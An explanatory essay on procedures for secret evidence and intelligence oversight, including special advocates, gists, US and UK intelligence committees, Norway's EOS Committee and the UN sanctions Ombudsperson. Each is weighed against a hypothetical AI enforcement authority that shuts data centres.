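The strongest critics include lawyers who do this work. The UK Human Rights Blog distinguishes the unfairness built into closed procedures from the unfairness added by poor support for the advocates. Nobody can remove the built-in unfairness without revealing the evidence. An advocate who cannot take instructions has to look for contradictions within the government's file, and may never learn that the client has an alibi or an innocent explanation.

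*Secret Evidence*, a report by the British law reform group JUSTICE, also lists as limitations restricted access to evidence, a lack of accountability and the absence of judicial control over who gets appointed. Parliament deliberately made the advocate not responsible to the excluded person, who therefore has little recourse if the advocate performs badly.

Many advocates refused new appointments because they had such poor support, according to The Guardian's *Unavoidably unfair*. The article is about Huda Ammori's challenge to the government's ban on Palestine Action, the protest group she helped found. Ammori had to leave court while the judges heard the secret part of the case. Advocates' refusals put some pressure on the government, which cannot easily use closed evidence if nobody will contest it. They can also leave an excluded person waiting for an advocate, or with a less experienced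 one.

The 2013 act required an independent review of the system as soon as practicable after five years. The UK government (2024) published its reply to the reviewer on May 29, 2024, almost eleven years after the act came into force.

A dispute in 2026 showed how much special advocates depend on the side they oppose. Rachel Toney had been a special advocate in a British lawsuit by Abu Zubaydah, who alleged that British intelligence was complicit in his torture by the CIA. The claim settled in July 2025, so he got further than in the American case about the Polish prison. Toney then represented the interests of another Guantánamo prisoner, Abu Faraj al-Libi, and successfully used documents from the earlier case in closed hearings about disclosure. On January 20, 2026, staff from the Government Legal Department, which acts for the government in court, entered her office and took sensitive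 papers from her safe. Some were legally privileged, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*.

Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge who had first tried to lift the Afghan injunction, ruled on the incident in June. He held that the ordinary court rules on disclosed documents apply to special advocates too. That gives the government a proper way to object if an advocate takes papers from one case into another, but it hardly justifies the government's lawyers emptying the special advocates' safe. Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office*, whose title uses another name for al-Libi, argues that the removal struck at the foundations of the system. A cleared overseer would be just as vulnerable to having files removed if the agency being overseen controlled the room where they were kept.

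### The right to a gist

European judges have tried to address the break in communication by requiring a gist, a summary of the secret evidence that gives the affected person enough to answer the case. The main ruling is *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), from the European Court of Human Rights. It concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain detained without trial after the September 11 attacks, partly on closed evidence that special advocates contested.

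The court accepted that a special advocate can do much to make up for the lack of an open hearing, but only if the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. It applied this test to each detainee separately. Some had received open allegations detailed enough to meet it, such as meetings with named suspects at particular times and places, which they could have answered with an alibi or another explanation. Two others knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, and had seen evidence about the money but nothing that linked it to terrorism. Two more had received only general claims that they belonged to extremist groups. The court found a violation of the right to challenge detention for these four.

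Later in 2009 Britain's highest court applied the same test to control orders. The government argued that disclosure would be pointless when the closed evidence was overwhelming. Lord Phillips, the senior judge, answered that a court can rarely be sure of this, because evidence that looks conclusive may have an explanation that only the accused can give. For example, a one-sentence gist would have let Anthropic correct the government's mistake about its access to deployed models.

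In *ZZ* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused to readmit for security reasons. The court held that the government must always tell the person the essence of the grounds for its decision. It may withhold the evidence behind those grounds if disclosure would endanger lives or reveal investigative methods, but the judge must then consider how far to trust evidence that the person could not answer. The EU's courts made comparable demands in the *Kadi* litigation over United Nations sanctions.

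In the data-centre case, the grounds might be that the company trained a model above the permitted limit in a particular building between March and May. The managers could answer with power records and training logs. The engineer's report would be evidence, and the authority could keep it secret. The distinction between grounds and evidence works less well when the allegation would reveal the source, for example if only a few people knew about the training run. Under *A. and Others* the authority would still have to disclose enough for the managers to answer or stop relying on the report, so protecting the engineer might mean letting the data centre reopen.

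Judges have limited the right to a gist according to what the person stands to lose. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer had lost his security clearance after police arrested some of his relatives in a terrorism investigation. He sued for discrimination. The UK Supreme Court held that he had no absolute right to a gist, because the case concerned his employment rather than his liberty. In 2018 the court also declined to guarantee a gist to people who challenge a police search warrant.

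The rule can also cover companies. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal required a gist for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from the British financial sector. An order to close a data centre is probably more like that case than like a search warrant, because it can destroy a business rather than just disrupt it. But the rule depends on human rights law that binds European states, so a global authority would owe companies a gist only if its founding treaty required one.

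### Two companies in American courts

American law has no general system of special advocates, but companies have won a more limited right. In 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them because of national security risks that he did not explain. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had taken the company's property without due process, and that it owed Ralls notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence.

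The judges in *Ralls* did not require the government to disclose anything classified, so the ruling, like the California ruling for Anthropic, would barely help the company in the data-centre case. *Ralls* also gives officials a reason to classify more, since they don't have to disclose what they classify. A court can reduce that incentive by checking whether the classified passages really need protection, but the effect depends on how closely judges look.

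TikTok's case raised a different issue, because the government wanted the judges to read evidence that the company could not. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. When TikTok sued, the government filed part of its evidence in secret. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), but based its decision only on the public record. The Court relied mainly on Congress's fear that China could collect data about the app's 170 million American users. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch welcomed the Court's refusal to consider the secret filing and wrote that such filings raise obvious constitutional concerns.

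TikTok still lost, but it could answer everything that the justices relied on, and anyone can read and dispute their reasons. This approach works only if the public evidence is strong enough to decide the case. A court that took this approach in the data-centre case would have to lift the order, even if the secret evidence were true and the model dangerous.

### What each method gives

The methods distribute information very differently among the person affected, the judge and the public.

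| Method | Affected person | Judge | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets privilege | Cannot use the evidence and may lose the whole case | May rule on the claim without reading the evidence | Usually learns that the government claimed the privilege |
| Special advocate without a gist | Has someone to argue for them who cannot ask them questions | Reads the evidence and hears it contested | Gets an open judgment with gaps |
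| Special advocate with a gist | Can answer the main allegations | Also hears the person's explanation | Gets an open judgment, possibly with the gist |
| Unclassified file, as in *Ralls* | Can rebut only what the government left unclassified | Sees a rebuttal of part of the case | Can often follow the unclassified part |
| Public record only, as in *TikTok* | Can answer everything that counts | Decides with less information | Can read the full basis of the decision |

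Under the privilege, officials who need a secret report to justify their action must reveal it or do without it, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. This seldom helps the person affected, who is usually the one suing and so has to prove the case. For an enforcement authority, the burden of proof may therefore matter as much as the rule on secrecy. If the authority had to justify every shutdown in court, claiming the privilege would weaken its own case.

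Special advocates inform the judge more than they inform the affected person. They can find errors that are visible in the file but will often miss those that only the affected person could recognise. Giving that person a gist of the evidence helps to catch these errors and reveals less than handing over the documents. Security clearance does not guarantee that an advocate can see the file. *Classified Information in Federal Court* (Reagan, 2008) describes American lawsuits over warrantless surveillance in which some government filings were so secret that judges could not store them in their chambers. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not read these filings even if they had clearance, and neither could the judges' law clerks.

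A workable procedure for secret evidence may also encourage governments to use more of it. Britain first used closed procedures in a few immigration cases, then allowed them in ordinary civil claims sixteen years later. Parliament receives annual figures on how often the government uses them under the 2013 act, so their growth is easier to track than that of the state secrets privilege. But the figures arrive late. The UK government's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), which covers the year to June 24, 2025, appeared in June 2026.

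## Legislative committees that oversee intelligence agencies

Judges usually learn of a secret programme only when an agency seeks approval for it or someone sues, but legislators can ask about any programme at any time, and can change the law or cut funding if they dislike the answer. For much of the Cold War, American legislators preferred not to ask. In 1956, when the Senate debated and rejected a permanent committee to oversee the CIA, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who already received briefings from the agency, said there were things he would rather not know.

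### The Church and Pike inquiries

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. Both chambers of Congress opened investigations the next year. Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, led the Senate inquiry. His committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. The NSA had obtained copies of millions of telegrams, and the FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King Jr. Some of these programmes had run for decades under presidents of both parties.

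The House inquiry, under Otis Pike of New York, ended in a fight over secrecy. In January 1976 the House voted not to publish Pike's report until the president had cleared it. Someone leaked it anyway, and a New York newspaper printed long extracts.

The Senate set up its permanent intelligence committee on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22, two decades after the first such proposals (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The House followed in 1977. The Senate acted by resolution instead of by law. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA and the White House objected to letting a committee declassify information, and a resolution let the Senate claim that power without an immediate constitutional battle. But a resolution lacks the force of law, so the executive branch never had to accept the claim.

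The Senate tried to keep the new committee from becoming partisan or too friendly to the agencies. Under the rules in the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*, the majority party had only one more seat than the minority, eight to seven, and a vice chairman from the minority ran the committee when the chairman was absent. Members had to leave after eight years. The Senate dropped that limit in 2004, partly because senators were leaving just as they had learned the subject.

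### What the agencies must report

By law, the president and the agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including failures, illegal activities and significant plans. Agencies are supposed to report, for example, an operation that might get people killed or a collection technique that differs sharply from earlier ones.

Each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). It then generally has 14 days to notify the committees, counted from its own decision that the matter is reportable, so the deadline never begins if the agency doesn't make that decision. If the enforcement authority had to inform a legislative committee of "significant" shutdowns, its own staff might decide that closing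 one data centre did not qualify.

When the armed forces gather intelligence to prepare for a possible battle, they can classify the work as a traditional military activity, which is exempt from the notice rules for covert action. Congress has complained that the military overuses one such label, "operational preparation of the environment", and so avoids oversight by the intelligence committees.

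### The eight-leader briefing

The strictest rules apply to covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each operation in a written "finding" and notify the committees as soon as possible afterwards. In an emergency, the president may approve an operation first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise actions that have already happened or that would break the law.

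In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may report a covert action finding to only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Since Congress changed the procedure in 2010, the president must, after 180 days, either show the finding to every member of both committees or explain why access should stay limited.

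Administrations sometimes brief only the four committee leaders on secret activities other than covert action. No statute provides for this, but the committees accepted it, and it has covered some very large programmes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, President George W. Bush's administration told only those four when it first informed Congress of its warrantless wiretapping. Ron Wyden, who was on the Senate committee at the time, complained in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that the rest of the committee heard nothing. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2005, four years after it began.

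Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, was one of the few who did know. In 2003 he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not let a typist see the letter. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without staff or counsel. The programme continued after he sent the letter. A leader briefed in the same way about the data-centre case could not ask an AI engineer whether the intercepted message really described a prohibited training run.

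In 2009 Dennis Blair, President Obama's nominee for director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither the wiretapping nor the CIA's detention of terrorism suspects had been covert action, so the eight-leader rule should not have applied to them. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the public record on the detention programme was inconsistent. Whether or not Blair was right, the members he thought entitled to notice could not have demanded it, because they did not know the programmes existed.

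Briefing only a few legislators reduces the risk of leaks, and some operations would fail if 37 legislators and their staff heard about them. It also protects the administration politically, because officials can later say that Congress knew.

### Budgets, subpoenas and the power to publish

Both committees can hold hearings, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. In the Senate, either the chairman or the vice chairman can sign a subpoena. The committees also write the yearly bill that authorises intelligence spending, which has classified annexes. This gives them leverage, but separate appropriations committees provide the money, and an agency that meets hostility from one kind of committee can seek support from the other.

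The Senate committee can also publish classified information over the president's objection, at least on paper:

1. Any member may ask for a vote on publishing, and the committee must hold it within five days.
2. If a majority favours publication and the executive branch wants the material kept secret, the committee notifies the president. Since 2004 it has had to consult the Senate's party leaders first.
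3. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the committee may refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes in public without revealing the secret.

In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leaks, the Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that nobody had used this provision in nearly forty years. Critics took that as proof that Congress was unwilling to challenge the agencies in public. *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), on the blog Point of Order, noted that the full Senate had apparently never voted under the provision and suggested that the elaborate procedure was part of the reason. The procedure is unlikely to be the main reason,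 since the committee seldom takes even the first step. A majority of its members would have to oppose a president who warns that publication will endanger the country, and they would share the blame if anything went wrong.

The House committee has a similar power and did use it in January 2018. Its Republican majority voted to release a memo accusing the FBI of misleading the surveillance court about Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser, but voted against releasing the Democrats' reply. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) saw this as a sign of bad faith. The president at first blocked the reply, which came out about four weeks later. The inspector general later confirmed that the Page applications had serious faults, so the subject deserved attention. But until the reply came out, the public had only one party's selection from a secret file and could not check it.

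### Why members have little reason to look

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that weak oversight is a rational response to the incentives legislators face. The work wins few votes, because a senator who improves farm policy can tell farmers about it, but one who spends an afternoon in a secure room reading about satellite costs cannot tell voters what that achieved. Few members arrive with expertise in intelligence, and acquiring it takes years because so little of the material is available outside that room. Hardly any outside groups can help. Banks, unions and environmental organisations give other committees plenty of information about what agencies are doing wrong, but civil liberties groups that would do the same for intelligence can't see the programmes.

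The rules of Congress make the shortage of expertise worse. Members may normally have only two personal aides with security clearances, although senators on a few committees get a third. Aides in a representative's personal office cannot get access to "sensitive compartmented information", which covers much of the material on sources and methods (Congressional Research Service, *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, 2026). The intelligence committees have their own cleared staff. A representative who is not on the House committee may have to ask its chair for access, and the committee can refuse, offer a briefing instead of the documents, or forbid notes.

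Zegart's account explains ordinary years better than scandals. Voters rewarded Church's inquiry for a while, and the 2018 memo shows that members become very interested in secret files when they might hurt the other party. So the incentives favour oversight that produces a partisan story and discourage duller work, such as checking whether a search filter works as described.

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by auditing files, inspecting offices and questioning officials at random. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for someone who has been harmed to complain, and then investigate. Fire alarm oversight takes much less of legislators' time, and McCubbins and Schwartz thought it usually worked better, because the people affected by an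 agency know more about its mistakes than any committee does.

Secrecy prevents complaints that would alert oversight committees to abuse, because people don't know when the NSA has collected their messages. The law on foreign surveillance relies partly on technology companies to object for their customers. In an April letter to House colleagues, Wyden (2026) doubted that they still would, because the largest were trying to win the administration's favour and outsiders would never learn whether they had objected. If the companies don't object, only leakers and journalists are left to alert the committees.

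Unlike the target of a wiretap, the company in the data-centre case knows about the shutdown order and can complain to a legislator the same day. But it cannot tell the legislator what the authority got wrong, so the legislator still has to read the classified file.

Committees can patrol for problems without waiting for a complaint, but they need records to do so. Since 2024, the FBI's deputy director has had to approve "sensitive" searches of foreign-surveillance data, such as searches for journalists or politicians. Mother Jones reported that there were 839 of these searches in 2025, up more than 200 percent in a year. The bureau would not explain the rise. According to Wyden's letter, the Justice Department's inspector general had asked the FBI to keep a spreadsheet of all requests that reached the deputy director, including those he refused. The FBI declined, saying this would take additional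 resources.

### The Senate study of CIA detention

The largest review by any intelligence committee began after a press report. Most members of the Senate committee had learned of the CIA's detention programme only in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it publicly. In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the programme.

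The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records for its study of the agency's detention and interrogation program. The CIA would not let the records leave its control, so the staff worked in a building the agency leased in Virginia, using agency computers and a separate section of the network. The committee also requested about 9,400 documents over which the White House might have claimed executive privilege, but never received them. Republicans withdrew from the work within months, after the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into some of the interrogations and CIA officers stopped giving interviews. The finished study had more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes. The committee approved it in December 2012 by nine votes to six.

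The staff had found among the files an internal CIA review, ordered by former director Leon Panetta, whose findings matched many of their conclusions. In its official reply to the study, the agency disputed those conclusions. CIA officials suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, and in January 2014 agency employees searched the committee's section of the network. The CIA's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

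Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee and had usually defended the intelligence agencies, accused the CIA on the Senate floor that March of possibly violating the Constitution. John Brennan, the CIA's director, at first dismissed the claim that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted no one on either side, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment for the five. The CIA controlled the room where the committee kept its papers, an arrangement similar to that of the special advocates' safe in London.

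In 2014 the committee voted to send the summary and conclusions to the president, who agreed to have them reviewed for release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2022). The committee did not use its own power to publish them. It then spent months arguing with the CIA over how much to black out. That December the public received about 500 pages, along with a sharp dissent from the committee's Republicans.

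The summary showed that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongly by its own standard, and had used its harshest methods on at least 39. It concluded that these methods had not been effective for getting intelligence, and that the CIA had given inaccurate information about them to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA accepted that it had made serious mistakes but insisted that the programme had produced useful intelligence. The Republicans objected that the staff had relied on documents and interviewed none of the people involved.

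The full study is still secret. When Republicans took over the Senate in 2015, the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the agencies to return their copies, and several later did. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the study belongs to Congress, which is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public cannot request it. President Obama put one copy among his presidential papers, so at least that copy should survive.

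The study is good evidence that a legislative committee can find out what an agency did and contradict its account in detail. It took more than five years, and the programme had ended before the work began. It also depended on a chairwoman willing to fight a president of her own party over the redactions. If the Senate had changed hands before the summary came out, the summary might have stayed secret too.

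### Senator Wyden's warnings

Senator Ron Wyden has been on the Senate Intelligence Committee since 2001, longer than any other current member of either chamber's intelligence committee. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He was referring to the ruling that let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not say so because it was classified.

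At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and when Wyden pressed him he added "not wittingly". Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question the day before, and afterwards they gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but it did not. Every member of the committee had access to information showing that the answer was wrong, and none corrected it in public. Three months later, Snowden's leaks revealed that it was wrong. Clapper first described his reply as the "least untruthful" one he could give, then apologised to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" statement, saying he had been thinking of a different programme.

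A truthful yes from Clapper would have revealed a classified programme, but he could have declined to answer in public, as officials often do. Wyden had set out to make the programme known by lawful means, but the hearing put a false denial on the record.

Wyden gave a similar warning in a March 2026 speech, *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance*. He told senators that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications, that "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans". Several administrations had refused his requests to declassify it, and he predicted that people would be "stunned" that declassification had taken so long. The technology blog Techdirt calls such announcements the "Wyden Siren" in *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again*. Listeners learn from them that something is wrong, but little else.

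The interpretation Wyden meant in his earlier speech is separate from the surveillance court's secret ruling of March 17, which came a week after that speech. In *FISA*, a floor speech of April 16, 2026, he called the interpretation a "separate, secret law problem". By then the director of national intelligence had refused his latest request to publish it. The distinction matters because the government has a statutory deadline for releasing the court's ruling, whereas Wyden has had to ask it to release the interpretation as a favour.

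Wyden could not describe the interpretation in public, so he described it in classified letters and left them in the secure reading rooms of the House and Senate. On June 3, he told colleagues that he had left another letter there, about the ruling (Wyden, 2026). Any member could read the letters, but only in those rooms, and could not discuss them with constituents, most of their staff or any outside lawyer.

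Other cleared overseers know about the interpretation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board discussed it in a classified annex to its 2023 report on section 702 but left it out of its 2026 report, according to Senator Wyden's office in *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*. By then the board had one member left.

Outsiders can judge the warning only by Senator Wyden's record. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Mother Jones that Wyden "does not cry wolf", and the phone-records case supports her. Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, has read the same material and accuses Wyden of "distorting" it. Wyden was right in 2011 that a surprising interpretation existed, and several courts later disagreed about whether it was lawful. The new interpretation may also surprise the public and be defensible to some judges, which would still be a reason to publish it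 before Congress votes.

### Why members do not simply say it

The US Constitution provides that members of Congress may not be questioned "in any other place" for what they say in debate. A senator therefore could not be prosecuted for reading the secret interpretation aloud on the Senate floor, as The Intercept points out in *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers*.

Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska, tested this protection in June 1971. He called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, and placed thousands of pages in the record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that neither he nor the aide who helped him could be questioned about the meeting, but that the protection did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher to print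 the papers.

Members have rarely followed his example. The immunity protects them from being questioned outside their chamber, but the chamber itself can still punish them. The Senate forbids members of its intelligence committee to disclose classified information without a committee vote, and when it created the committee in 1976, it assigned its ethics committee to investigate leaks. Penalties can include removal from the committee and expulsion from the Senate. Since 1995, representatives have also had to swear not to reveal classified information, an oath senators do not take.

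Losing the committee seat may be the most effective threat against a member who is considering disclosure. A member who reveals one secret probably won't be shown the next, and the agencies may brief the whole committee less candidly. On April 30, Wyden offered a bill to force the release of the March ruling (Wyden, 2026). When he pressed for publication, Cotton warned him that "one of these days, there are going to be some consequences", although Wyden had disclosed nothing classified.

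Legislators also have a good reason to stay silent, because one acting alone, without the agency's knowledge of its own sources, may misjudge what a disclosure will reveal. The Senate's release procedure exists so that no one has to make that judgment alone. But it begins with a majority vote, which a senator in Wyden's position would very likely lose, so in practice such a senator must choose between giving a vague warning and breaking the rules.

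### Britain's committee

The UK Parliament created its Intelligence and Security Committee in 1994 and strengthened it through the 2013 act that also extended closed court procedures. The prime minister nominates the committee's nine members from both Houses after consulting the leader of the opposition. Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. The committee can review the agencies' spending, policies and, within limits, past operations, but ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. It sends each report to the prime minister, who may remove passages for security reasons before Parliament sees it.

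The prime minister therefore influences both who joins the committee and what it publishes. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics. He did not clear it before that December's election. The old committee could not press him afterwards because it had dissolved with Parliament, and a new one did not meet until July 2020. Johnson's party tried to install its preferred chairman, but the members elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, and the party expelled him from its parliamentary group. The committee published the report within days. The episode shows that members can resist a prime minister, but that a prime minister can still delay an unwelcome report past an election without having to justify any redactions.

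The committee also investigated Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees after the September 11 attacks. In 2018 it reported 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected mistreatment. The committee then ended the inquiry because the government had restricted access to witnesses so tightly that it did not think it could produce an authoritative account. The US Senate committee also had incomplete evidence, with millions of documents but no interviews with the officers involved. It chose to continue, and did not need a minister's permission to do so.

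The government can also weaken the committee without refusing it documents, by controlling its staff and budget. The committee's staff worked for the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government and contains some of the intelligence bodies the committee oversees. In May 2025 the committee warned that this control was undermining its independence, and that without more money it might have to stop work.

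The committee has since taken on extra duties. In February 2026 the House of Commons demanded the government's papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Officials refer these papers to the committee when they think redactions are needed to protect national security or foreign relations. In a November letter, the Cabinet Office's most senior official told the chairman, Lord Beamish, to expect another batch (Little, 2026). Legislators therefore help decide what stays secret before publication, which American committees seldom do. The referrals also add to the work of a small staff.

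Another British case suggests why overseers should read an agency's files for themselves. In July 2026 an intelligence watchdog reported that MI5, the domestic security service, had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). The government responded with plans for tighter oversight. A committee that relies on what officials choose to tell it could be misled in the same way.

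### Norway's committee of outsiders

Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the seven members of the committee that oversees the intelligence and security services, usually called the EOS Committee, but does not allow sitting members of parliament to serve on it. Members have included lawyers, academics, technical specialists and former politicians. They hold the highest clearance, and their secretariat answers to the committee rather than to a ministry.

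The committee began work in 1996, as a commission of inquiry reported that the police security service had illegally watched left-wing Norwegians for decades. During that inquiry, the service had asked Germany for the East German secret police's file on Berge Furre, a member of the commission, much as the CIA later looked into people who were investigating it. In Norway, the head of the service and a cabinet minister resigned when the request became public.

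The EOS Committee relies mainly on patrol-style oversight. Its members and staff regularly visit the services, sometimes without notice, and search the services' computer systems themselves instead of relying on officials to select documents. The committee also restores a limited form of fire-alarm oversight by checking the files when someone complains of suspected unlawful surveillance. It can tell the person whether it found grounds to criticize the security police, but not whether they were under surveillance.

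This design removes the electoral incentives that Zegart describes and makes it easier to find members with expertise, but it has substantial drawbacks. The committee checks whether the services obey the law and respect individual rights, and leaves others to judge whether a programme is wise or worth its cost. It cannot order a service to stop anything, change the law or cut a budget. It reports to the Storting, and the politicians decide whether to act. That may be enough in a country where governments usually respond to criticism from such a body, but an agency prepared to ignore the committee would have less to fear from it than from a hostile US Senate committee.

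Even the EOS Committee does not have full access, because the foreign intelligence service can ordinarily withhold the identities of its human sources and certain sensitive information supplied by foreign partners. A body on the Norwegian model could probably establish that the enforcement authority had a report from an engineer inside the data centre and had followed its own procedures. If the same exception applied, the body might never learn who the engineer was or whether a competitor was paying him.

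## International bodies that act on intelligence from states

Norway's overseers may have to do without some information that foreign partners supplied. An international body has this problem with nearly all of its intelligence, because that intelligence comes from states. The United Nations has no spy satellites or informants, and it cannot make the American or Chinese government show it a file. It can mark its own papers confidential, but it has no classification law that binds people around the world. States therefore choose what to share with it, and often forbid it to pass the material on. An AI enforcement authority would face the same difficulty. The closest precedents are the UN's terrorism sanctions and its arms inspections.

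### How a name gets onto the sanctions list

In 2000 the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on a named individual, Osama bin Laden. A committee of the Council's fifteen members now keeps a list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Every country must freeze their assets, refuse them entry and stop them from getting arms.

A state proposes a name and submits a "statement of case" giving its reasons. If no other member objects before a deadline, which was 48 hours in the early years, the name goes on the list. The other members usually see a summary of the case, while the proposing state keeps the intelligence behind it. The UN Security Council has urged all countries to nominate people and to add information about those already listed.

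The Council had expected to target politicians and other prominent figures. After the September 11 attacks it added many private individuals, and at first they had no way to get off the list. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) quotes a senior UN official as saying that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". From 2002, listed people could ask their own government to take up their case with the state that had proposed listing them, but this did not help anyone whose government was unwilling. In 2006 the Council set up a "Focal Point", an office that forwarded requests for removal to the committee without judging them.

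### What the EU courts required for Kadi

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He sued in the EU's courts. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that merely carried out a binding Security Council decision.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It held that the EU's own regulation had to respect fundamental rights, whatever its origin, though the court claimed no power over the Security Council. Nobody had told Kadi why he was listed, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not check the decision. The court accepted that the EU could not warn him beforehand, but said the EU should have given him the reasons when it froze the assets, or soon afterwards. The judges kept the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its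 procedure.

The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled on that decision and required more than the gist it had required for ZZ a few weeks earlier. At least one of the reasons had to be specific enough to answer and supported by evidence, which the EU had to produce. The judges would read any evidence withheld as secret, decide whether the secrecy was justified and weigh that evidence as in ZZ's case.

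The Commission could not meet this test because it had only the summary. One allegation was that people might have met at a Bosnian bank, in which Kadi had held shares, to plan an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia, but the EU had no evidence of such a meeting. The court found another allegation, that Kadi's firms in Albania had passed money to extremists, too vague for him to answer. It ruled in his favour, although by then the UN committee had removed him from the list.

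The EU lost because it had frozen Kadi's assets for years on others' allegations and could not show a judge any proof. The judgment does not establish that he was innocent. In March 2012 an American judge had rejected his challenge to separate sanctions that the US Treasury had imposed using its own file on him.

The EU's judges could not remove a name from the UN list, but the UN needs national governments to freeze the money. Biersteker and van den Herik describe fears at the time that European states would stop applying binding UN sanctions if their highest court told them to, and that other countries would then take the sanctions less seriously. An AI enforcement authority would probably also depend on national officials to enter a data centre or cut its power. Domestic courts could stop those officials even without jurisdiction over the authority.

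### How the Ombudsperson reviews a case

The Security Council responded to the litigation in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal from the terrorism list. According to Lang's *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (2021), a court was never a possibility. The procedure has six steps, and the dates below come from the case of Yassine Chekkouri in the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024).

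1. The listed person writes directly to the office, with or without a lawyer. The office sent Chekkouri's request to the committee on June 23, 2023.
2. The Ombudsperson spends four to six months collecting information from the state that proposed the name, the person's own country, committee members and a team of UN sanctions experts. In this case that took until December 23.
3. In the "dialogue phase", normally two to four months, the Ombudsperson puts questions to the person, usually in a face-to-face interview, and writes a report with a recommendation. The report on Chekkouri went to the committee on April 23, 2024.
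4. Translators put the report into the UN's six official languages, and the Ombudsperson presents it to the committee. The presentation took place on June 21.
5. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list. If the recommendation is removal, the name comes off unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. Chekkouri came off the list on August 23.
6. The person receives a copy of the report with security-sensitive passages blacked out. Chekkouri's was sent on September 6.

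The fifth step dates from 2011. Before then, any one committee member could block the removal of a name. Now the state that proposed the name must persuade all the other members to reject the Ombudsperson's recommendation, and Biersteker and van den Herik report that this has never happened. The rules also let one member refer a removal to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The recommendations are therefore not legally binding, although the Council has always followed them. Even after the 2011 change, a United Nations special rapporteur described the lack of due process as "inherent" in the system.

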